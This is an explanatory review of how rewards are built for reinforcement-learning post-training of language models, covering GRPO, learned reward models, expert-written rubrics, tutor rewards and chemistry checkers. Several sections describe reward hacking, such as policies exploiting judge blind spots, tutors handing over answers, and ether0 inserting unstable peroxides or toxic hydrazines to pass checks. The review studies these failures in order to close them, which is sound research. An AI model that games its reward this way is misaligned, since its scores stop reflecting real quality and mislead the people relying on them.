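# Hand-specified reward functions and learned reward models for training language models with expert knowledge

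## Reinforcement learning for language models and the sources of reward

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This alone does not make the model answer questions well, so developers add a second phase called post-training. Reinforcement learning is one of the main post-training methods. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

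The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. What a doctor, a lawyer or a chemist knows about good answers can influence reinforcement learning only by changing that number. People can write the rule themselves, or train a second model to predict their judgements and use its output as the reward. Many systems use both methods.

### The training loop

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four steps. The algorithm draws a prompt from a collection, such as a patient's question about chest pain. The model in training, called the policy, generates one or more responses by sampling, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The reward function gives each response a numerical score. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring responses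 more probable.

The reward function can be any procedure that returns a number, such as a unit test, a chemistry simulator or a nurse's rating, because the algorithm does not need to know how a small change in wording would change the score. Usually the whole response gets one score at the end, regardless of its length, and that score does not show which sentences contributed to it.

Written as a formula, training looks for the policy π that maximises

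E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy samples for it, r is the reward function, and E is the average over prompts and responses. π₀ is the starting model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours text to which the starting model gave low probability.

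The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.04 when training a mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath*. At that value, if the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, the penalty for that response is about 0.09, which is 0.04 times the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3). The penalty keeps the policy's language fluent and limits how far the policy can exploit flaws in the reward. Some recent work drops it. For example, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with no effective KL penalty.

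Sampling limits what reinforcement learning can teach, since a response that the policy never produces is never rewarded. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. When the reward also gave correct credit for partial progress, training could instil behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. This favours rewards that score each criterion separately, at least where good expert answers are rare in the policy's early samples.

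### GRPO and the comparison within a group

A reward of 0.6 might be excellent for a hard question but poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline for comparison. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets this baseline by training a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid training this second model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

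In a made-up example, four responses to a user who reports chest pain since the morning receive rewards with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges an emergency call and asks about breathlessness | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| Urges an emergency call | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Suggests seeing a doctor this week | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
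| Suggests an antacid | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update pushes token probabilities up in the two emergency-call responses and down in the other two, more strongly where the advantage is larger. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving any one token's probability. All the tokens in a response share its advantage, so the update also pushes up the probability of a false sentence in the best response.

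Each advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 would produce the same four advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences as large as big ones. If the small differences are just noise in the scoring, the policy trains on noise. If all four responses earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

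GRPO works the same way wherever the rewards come from. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, while Plesner and colleagues used a language model to check responses against written criteria.

### Learned reward models

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. For text, developers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then fit that number to people's choices between pairs of responses.

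The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, and 1/1.223 is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts an 82% chance that a person picks A. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is about 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

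Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. Like a chess rating, a score of 2.0 has meaning only relative to other scores.

The best-documented early example of a reward model for general instructions is in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The data set held about 33,000 training prompts, and each ranking of nine responses yielded 36 pairs. In a test that split the labellers into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another about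 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have.

Those labellers had passed a screening for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, but it did not test their knowledge of fields such as medicine or law. Expert knowledge enters a reward model of this kind only if experts make the comparisons, and even then the model learns from their choices without seeing their reasons.

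### From hand-written to learned

Reward functions differ in how much of the scoring rule people write and how much comes from data.

| Source of the reward | What people write | What comes from data |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks an answer | The correct answer or constraint, and the checking code | Nothing |
| Written criteria applied by a judge model | The criteria, and often their weights | The judge model's reading of each response |
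| Hand-written features with fitted weights | The list of features to measure | How much each feature counts |
| A fully learned scorer | Instructions for the people who compare responses | The scoring rule |

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, uses simple checking programs. For school mathematics problems, a program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer, giving a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. For instructions about the form of a response, a small function tests each type of constraint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checking, unit tests for code, database lookups and the outcomes of games. All of these methods need an answer that a program can recognise, so they cannot check most of what a good doctor tells a frightened patient.

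Rewards can also come from written criteria, which cover a wider range of tasks. A criterion is one checkable statement about a response, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care", and a rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt or one kind of task. A language model, called the judge model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of criteria met, so meeting three out of four gives 0.75. Plesner and colleagues give criteria positive or negative weights, so a criterion can describe a fault and lower the score if the response has it.

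An older approach fits weights to hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work on learning from preferences that assumed the reward was linear in hand-coded features. For medical text, the features might be reading level, the number of warnings and the presence of a dosage, with doctors' comparisons setting the weight of each. The resulting reward is easy to inspect, but a quality missing from the features can affect the score only by correlating with a listed feature.

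Both of these middle cases combine hand-specified and learned parts. This is obvious with fitted weights but easier to overlook with a rubric, because its criteria look like rules even though the judge model that applies them is learned. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes judge models as "generative" reward models, which give their judgments as text. When a physician writes the criterion "conveys appropriate urgency", the judge model's training determines what counts as appropriate. In the usual broad sense, a hand-specified reward is any reward whose criteria people wrote down, whether a program or a model checks them.

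Learned reward models also involve written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions for each task. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated robot was "standing upright", and the reward learned from those choices trained the robot better than the hand-written bonus for standing upright.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Every training reward in this range is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while that quality falls or stays flat. Despite the name, it requires no intent, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

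Christiano and colleagues saw a policy exploit a learned reward in the video game Pong. A program made the comparisons in place of people, preferring whichever clip earned more of the game's actual reward. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Policies can exploit hand-written rewards too. In the film-quotation experiment, the reward checked whether the quotation appeared anywhere in the response, so Clay and colleagues added a length penalty to stop the policy from earning the reward by rambling. *PaperGym* (2026) notes that when rubrics are used, the policy can exploit the judge model's blind spots.

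Writers disagree about how much protection a checking program gives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the method's key advantage is that it has no reward-model error, and names one remaining failure, in which a response passes the check without being correct. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes both hand-designed and learned rewards as vulnerable. The results in *Tulu 3* support the more cautious view. Its mathematics checkers were accurate, but they checked only the final number and not the other things people want from a model. Policies that trained under a weak KL penalty and moved far from the starting model typically had lower average scores across a wider set of tests. Researchers call this over-optimisation, when the proxy reward still rises but true quality declines.

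### A short history

Deep reinforcement learning had its first large successes in domains where people could state the reward exactly. Video games supply a score, and engineers wrote reward formulas for simulated robots using distances, positions and velocities. Christiano and colleagues turned to learned rewards for goals that people can recognise but not define, and gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Their method taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Other researchers applied the approach to text, first for tasks such as summarisation. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instructions of all kinds, and their labellers preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a learned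 reward model, became the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Hand-specified rewards returned to use in mathematics and code. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of human-feedback training but replaced the reward model with a checking function, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards made the results noisier. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, also relied on rule-based rewards, and in August 2026 *PaperGym* described verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning. This approach does not cover open-ended tasks, where no program can confirm that an answer is right, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, see the spread of rubrics as a response to that gap. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning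 for Language Models*, trace the idea of training on written principles to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback according to a list of principles, and to OpenAI's 2024 rule-based rewards for safety. Most of the rubric methods in their survey date from 2025 and 2026. Plesner and colleagues call rubric rewards "semi-verifiable" because a judge model's assessment replaces the deterministic check.

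## Turning expert principles into written criteria

Experts tend to describe good answers in broad principles, but a rubric needs specific criteria. The best records of how experts turn these principles into criteria come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing models. The benchmarks' criteria can also serve as rewards.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians contributed to it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance, and 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The legal contributors all had law degrees. The finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

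### From a case to a list of criteria

The first decision is which cases to write about. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts for questions that they or their peers would care about, or that clients had brought to them, and discouraged exam-style questions. They also encouraged the experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, because the right legal answer often depends on it and graders would otherwise have to guess which law the criteria assume.

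For each case, the expert then wrote between 10 and 30 criteria. Each criterion had to be correct, objective enough for most readers to agree on whether a response met it, and limited to one requirement. For example, a response that tells the user to call an ambulance but doesn't tell them not to drive only half meets the criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive". It is then unclear how the physician would have wanted the judge model to score it. Splitting the criterion in two removes this ambiguity. Together, the criteria also had to cover everything a perfect answer needs without overlapping, since an overlap penalises one mistake twice.

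The last rule was that a criterion must contain all the information needed to apply it, because the judge may lack the expert's knowledge. One PRBench task is about how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. Its rubric includes the correct definition of the ratio that a response should give, which is high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows.

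The same rubric shows how experts turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Good advice would tell the bank what to watch for, so one criterion requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers and lists examples. This is easy to check, but it fails a response with two excellent triggers and passes one with three mediocre ones. Another criterion, worth 10 points, requires all four steps of a response plan. It fits poorly with the rule about testing one thing, since a response with three of the steps earns no more from it than one with none.

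In both benchmarks, experts also give each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. PRBench contributors first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then picked a number within that level's range. A weight of 8 or more means the answer fails if it doesn't meet the criterion, while a weight of 1 to 3 means that meeting it is a welcome extra. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

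A second expert then reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the rules. At the end of the project, experts who had not written the task judged whether each criterion was valid and accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

### How far experts agree

The 93.9% figure shows that experts largely agree on what belongs in a rubric, but they agree less on whether a given response meets it. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade two models' responses to 101 tasks, and the graders' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

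*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the most detailed study of such disagreement. It analysed 60,896 physician judgments of whether a response met one of 34 criteria that recur across the benchmark. In 22.5% of cases, physicians who graded the same response against the same criterion disagreed. Nearly all cases had only two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them.

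Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts (81.8%) came from the particular combination of physician, response and criterion. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so badly worded criteria and lenient physicians don't explain much of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

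Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, against 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was 13.4% where the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, so physicians can apparently agree on how to handle an open medical question if they know the facts of the case. This is a reason to write fuller cases, but doing so would not remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No one in the data graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

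The Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts. The hardest cases often involved answers that were plausible overall but only implied an emergency threshold, a medication limit or a follow-up plan. For example, one physician might accept "Go to hospital if the fever gets worse", while another wants a specific temperature. If the experts can agree on a temperature, stating it in the criterion resolves the disagreement.

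This kind of disagreement matters more in training than in testing, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so a few borderline verdicts can decide which response it reinforces. If the experts are split on those verdicts, the developer has to choose one side's standard, and the policy learns it.

### Criteria that a model writes

Recruiting hundreds of professionals is expensive, so many developers have a language model write the criteria. The model can work from the question alone or from something an expert supplied, such as a reference answer. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods with expert-written rubrics. It scores eight models' responses to each task with both kinds of rubric and measures the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

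Without guidance, a model tends to write criteria that almost any response would pass. In one HealthBench conversation, a user says that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The model's first draft included sensible criteria, such as advising immediate use of an adrenaline injector. It also included "does not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home", which an evasive answer satisfies without giving any useful advice.

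Tkachenko and colleagues' method, Rubricon, is designed to remove such criteria. A model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. Further steps check for gaps, for example by generating a deliberately bad response that the rubric might miss. A final step deletes criteria that weak or evasive responses can pass, or that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one. In the peanut case, this step raised the correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.420 to 0.925.

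Averages were much lower, with the best results of any method tested being Rubricon's 0.388 on HealthBench and 0.516 on PRBench. Even good model-written rubrics therefore rank responses quite differently from expert-written ones.

Expert material seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. On PRBench, a model trained to write rubrics had a correlation of 0.226 when it saw only the question, and 0.353 when it also saw an expert's step-by-step reasoning and some sample responses. Because the reasoning and the responses were added together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the expert. On two other benchmarks, the model received sample responses but no expert reasoning, and the correlation rose on one and fell on the other.

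Reference answers can make criteria too narrow. Tkachenko and colleagues compared responses with an expert's answer and turned the differences into criteria, but the new criteria required the expert's particular choices. For instance, if a lawyer's reference answer proposes arbitration, "recommends arbitration" can become a criterion, and equally sound advice to go to court loses points. A lawyer who writes the criteria directly can allow for both.

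Experts can still write poor criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry tasks of another expert-written benchmark because some criteria were vague or hedged and the required numerical precision was inconsistent.

Tkachenko and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with those of the strongest rival method, then scored both policies on 500 other prompts using the physicians' own criteria. The Rubricon policy scored 0.739 and the other 0.708, and the gap remained when two different judge models regraded the responses. The experiment does not show how much is lost by using model-written rubrics instead of physicians' ones, because Tkachenko and colleagues report no score for a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics.

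*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise in which experts write general criteria once and a model adapts them to each question. Practising physicians wrote 50 criteria for medicine, and doctoral students wrote 103 for mathematics. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria and rewrites them as specific checks, which other models review and reword. Experts inspect samples, and when they disagree with the judge model, they work out whether the judge was wrong, the question's rubric was flawed or the general criterion needs changing.

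Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different rubrics and tested it on 500 HealthBench conversations and three sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the criteria | HealthBench sample | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.4 | 23.3 |
| Five generic criteria | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| Separate rubrics for each question, with no shared expert list | 47.3 | 33.0 |
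| Expert list adapted to each question, before review | 48.2 | 36.7 |
| Expert list adapted to each question, after review | 50.5 | 41.6 |

Wang and colleagues credit the expert list for the expert-based rubrics' advantage over the separate ones, which was 3.3 points on HealthBench. But the fourth row suggests that much of this advantage came from the review by other models. Without that review, the advantage on HealthBench was less than a point, and the expert-based rubrics did worse than the separate ones on the other two mathematics tests. The separate rubrics also came from other datasets, so they may have differed in ways besides lacking the expert list. The results are stronger evidence for carefully edited, question-specific criteria than for expert authorship.

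### A worked example: teaching

Teaching illustrates the whole process of turning a principle into a reward, because researchers have revised the same reward several times. The principle is that a tutor should help a student solve a problem without giving away the answer, but models trained to be helpful tend to give it away.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, split the principle in two. To measure whether the tutor helped, they used a second language model as the student. After the conversation, the student model attempts the problem eight times with the whole conversation in view, and the share of correct answers is the solve rate, r_sol. To measure how the tutor helped, a judge model reads the conversation under two sets of instructions, one about giving away the answer and one about helpfulness, and applies each set twice.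 If every verdict is favourable, r_ped is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The reward is

r = r_sol + λ · (r_ped − 1)

An accepted conversation therefore earns its solve rate, and a rejected one earns its solve rate minus the penalty λ.

The size of λ determines whether training favours stating the answer or giving hints. Suppose one tutor states the answer and the student then gets all eight attempts right, while another gives only hints and the student gets three right. If λ is 0.5, the first tutor's reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second's is 3/8, or 0.375, so training favours stating the answer. If λ is 0.75, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.25, so training favours giving hints.

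Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor with several penalties and tested it on 500 new problems.

| Penalty λ | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

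With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer nine times out of ten. Larger penalties reduced this but also somewhat lowered the student's success, though the trend is uneven.

A principle can narrow when someone turns it into instructions for a judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe helpfulness as constructive support, suited to the context and given in a teacher's tone, but their judge's instructions reduce this mainly to a list of faults in style, such as long messages, a teacher who talks more than the student, or a switch of language. Neither set of instructions includes a check on whether what the tutor says is true. In one conversation that the paper prints as an example of good guidance, a student has pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9. The tutor leads the student to 81 and praises the result, but 81 was the number the student entered,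 so the correct answer is its square, 6,561.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of eight dimensions, drawn from rubrics in learning science, on which a judge model scores each conversation. Accuracy, completeness and not leaking the answer concern the task. The other five concern teaching: managing how much the student must take in at once, guiding by questions, prompting students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. The judge also has access to what the simulated student currently knows, so it can assess whether a hint suited that student.

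Training raised an outside judge model's average score for the tutor from 69.1 to 84.2. The largest gain, from 37.0 to 82.6, was in prompting reflection, which the earlier reward had not included. The judge scored the same eight dimensions used in training, so the blind comparisons by experienced teachers are better evidence. With ties counted as half, the teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model 66% of the time, but they preferred both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

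In the ablation study, which added components one at a time, reinforcement learning with the longer list had the side effect of lengthening conversations from about 7 rounds to nearly 17. Chang and colleagues then added a penalty for extra rounds, which brought the length back to about 7 but lowered the scores for guidance and adaptation.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that the trouble with the 2025 reward is how it measures learning. The student takes the test on the problem it has just discussed, while it can still see the tutor's words. Telling the student the answer is then the easiest way to raise the solve rate, so the penalty has to counteract the main reward.

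They changed the test in two ways. The student now attempts a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure. And a placeholder replaces everything the tutor said, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. The reward is based on the share of possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are each the share of correct answers in 16 attempts at the variant. A student who goes from 4 correct to 10 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. Two pass-or-fail conditions replace the adjustable penalty. If the tutor says anything false or gives away the solution, the conversation gets a fixed penalty regardless of the gain. A discount on positive gains also discourages long messages and long hidden reasoning.

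To see what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues removed one at a time and retrained a 4-billion-parameter tutor.

| Reward | Student's gain | Conversations that handed over the solution | Wins against a human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

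A separate learned reward model decided the wins in the last column. The 13% is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations were cut short.

The third row supports the argument about testing on the same problem, since handovers of the solution rose from 31% to 47% even with the condition against them. The second row shows that a better test is not enough on its own. Without the two conditions, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and the student's gain barely changed. The new test stops rewarding the tutor for handing over the solution but doesn't penalize it, so training doesn't discourage the behavior. These results come from one training run per version, at one model size.

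"Giving away the solution" is open to interpretation. Before training their model, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured that it leaked the solution in 29% of conversations. Macina and colleagues, using a different setup and judge, found that the same model did so in 93%. All three projects trained their tutors on simulated students, so none of them shows that real students learn more.

### Skill that experts cannot put into words

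Experts know more than they can state. A good teacher senses when a student is about to work something out and stays quiet, but may not be able to name the signs. Written criteria tend to leave out this tacit knowledge, because a criterion has to be explicit and most readers have to agree on how to apply it.

There is little direct evidence on how much is lost. One hint is that Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physician-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on the physicians' own rubrics. The physicians may have written their answers in a hurry, or the rubrics may miss part of their skill, since a rubric adds up points for things mentioned and part of a physician's skill is choosing what to leave out. In the peanut case, a short reply that said to call an ambulance, use an adrenaline injector and watch the friend's breathing earned only 0.208 out of 1.

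Experts' overall choices can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down, so they are a useful check on a written list. Chang and colleagues compared their judge model, which applies the eight teaching dimensions, with teachers' choices in 300 pairs of conversations. It matched the teachers 82% of the time overall and 69% when the two conversations were close in quality. Some of the mismatches could come from qualities missing from the list, errors by the judge model, or inconsistency among the teachers.

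Rewarding an outcome can avoid the problem because nobody has to describe the skill that produces it. The reward in *The Assistance Dilemma* does not specify any teaching technique, yet the 27-billion-parameter tutor's requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and its guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Copying human tutors would not have produced this mix, because about 29% of the human tutors' moves in the comparison data were giving answers or solving a problem with the student.

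However, the skill has to affect the outcome. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of the tutor's moves because a simulated student does not get discouraged. The tutor also stopped setting independent work. Teachers gradually withdraw help so that students can manage alone later, but each training conversation covered a single problem, and the benefit would have come only on later problems.

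## Checking whether a criterion is met: programs, formal rules and judge models

A criterion affects training only through the verifier, which is the program, simulator or model that judges whether a response meets it. The verifier can reject a response that meets the criterion (a false negative) or accept one that doesn't (a false positive). False negatives lower the verifier's recall, which is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and false positives lower its precision, which is the share of accepted responses that are correct.

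Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a geometry problem, all correct, and the verifier rejects one because it gives the angle as 90° instead of 0.5π. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the accepted responses each get an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73, which trains the policy to avoid writing the angle in degrees. Now suppose all four are wrong, but one contains a phrase that causes the verifier to accept it. That response gets +1.73, and the policy will use the phrase more often. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that verifier errors on a fixed set of responses only add noise, but during training any systematic error becomes an incentive.

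### Programs that check chemistry

Programs can check a lot of chemistry because molecules can be written as text. In the SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO. The open-source toolkit RDKit can read such a string, count the atoms and compare the molecule with others.

The research organisation FutureHouse used this to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that it released in June 2025. The training set had 640,730 problems, whose answers are all molecules or reactions (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). In most of the training, the reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and passed the check for its task, and 0 otherwise.

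| Task | What the policy must give | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | A molecule with the stated atoms | RDKit compares the formula, and a further check tests whether the molecule is plausible |
| Structure elucidation | The structure of a compound found in a given organism | RDKit measures similarity to the known structure, and 0.7 or more passes |
| Reaction prediction | The main product of a reaction | RDKit looks for an exact match with the recorded product |
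| Solubility edit | A more or less soluble version of a molecule | A trained model predicts solubility, and programs check the other constraints and plausibility |
| Retrosynthesis | A one-step reaction that makes a target molecule | A program looks up the ingredients in a catalogue, and a trained model predicts the product |
| Scent, toxicity and other properties | One of several listed molecules | A program compares the choice with the experimental result |

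The solubility and retrosynthesis tasks make up about 29% of the problems, so a sizeable part of this "verifiable" reward depends on learned models. The retrosynthesis check uses the Molecular Transformer model to predict what the proposed reaction would produce. When Narayanan and colleagues tested that model on reaction prediction, it got 64.1% of the products right, while ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer may do better on the retrosynthesis targets, which came from a set of robust, well-known reaction types. But where the policy is more accurate about chemistry than the model checking it, the reward can penalise a reaction that would work.

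Narayanan and colleagues knew of no predictor accurate enough to use for properties such as scent, so they turned laboratory measurements into multiple-choice questions. The answers can be checked exactly, but the policy can earn some rewards by guessing.

### Closing the loopholes

Each check covered only part of what a chemist means by a good answer, and the policy exploited what the checks left out. It met oxygen counts by inserting peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms bond to each other, often making the compound unstable. It raised predicted solubility by adding hydrazines, nitrogen compounds that are often toxic. Narayanan and colleagues tried to screen out implausible molecules with hand-written rules, machine-learning models and QED, a standard score for drug-likeness, but the policy found ways around all of them.

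*Automating Science*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Andrew White, one of the project's two supervisors, covers more of these loopholes. The policy added nitrogen gas, which a laboratory can buy, to reactions in which the gas took no part. It also used acid-base reactions that moved only one atom. White ended up building what the programme's summary calls a "ridiculous catalog" of purchasable compounds. It was even uncertain which compounds could exist, because a paper in *Nature* that year showed that compounds of six nitrogen atoms can exist under extreme conditions.

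The plausibility check that worked compares a proposed molecule with molecules that chemists have actually made. Narayanan and colleagues cut these known molecules into rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, then stored the pieces in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A proposed molecule passes only if all its rings and groups are in the filter. This blocks most chemical nonsense, but it also rejects molecules with new rings, which a drug designer might want.

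Molecules could pass every check and still be poor drug candidates. For example, the policy overused nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but usually undesirable in medicines. Narayanan and colleagues didn't want to mark such answers wrong, so in the last 50 training steps they gave a bonus to correct answers that avoided nitro groups and five other features.

Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026), in *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, use similar checks for their model, LLMol. RDKit can test whether a molecule is valid, whether its QED score is at least 0.9, or whether its similarity to a starting molecule is at least 0.6. LLMol's notation guarantees validity, because every string in it represents a valid molecule. RDKit calculates the property scores the same way every time, but they are estimates, and Ouyang, Lan and Lin concede that maximising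 them in isolation "may be of limited utility". One of these scores, QED, had failed as a safeguard in ether0.

### Comparing a procedure with a reference

A laboratory procedure is harder to check than a molecule, because chemists can carry out the same reaction in many acceptable ways. In *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model, QFANG, to write procedures using 24 standard actions, such as adding, filtering and changing the temperature. The reward compares each step with the step at the same position in a reference procedure from a patent.

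A step that breaks the format gets −1, and a well-formed step with the wrong type of action gets 0. A step with the right type gets 1 point, plus up to 1 for the parameters that define the operation and up to 1 for less important ones, so a perfect step gets 3. This gives the policy much more information than a single verdict on the whole procedure.

Liu and colleagues added two terms to prevent reward hacking. The first is a penalty for steps beyond the end of the reference procedure. A fixed penalty could make the policy's procedures too short or too long, so the penalty depends on what other responses earn at the same position. For example, if three responses earn 6 points in total for a sixth step that their references include, and two others add a sixth step that their references lack, each of those two loses 3 points. This makes the average at that position zero. The second term counteracts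 a drift towards types of action that easily score points. If a type makes up 10% of the reference actions but only 5% of the policy's, choosing it earns a bonus of 0.5, provided that this exceeds a set threshold.

Liu and colleagues keep the comparison simple by counting an equivalent but different action as wrong. The check goes position by position, so one harmless extra step near the start could misalign every later step. The reference itself may also be poor. One patent in the training data used a four-fold excess of a reactive ingredient and reported a yield of 4%. QFANG proposed a much smaller amount, but this reward would give no credit for that correction.

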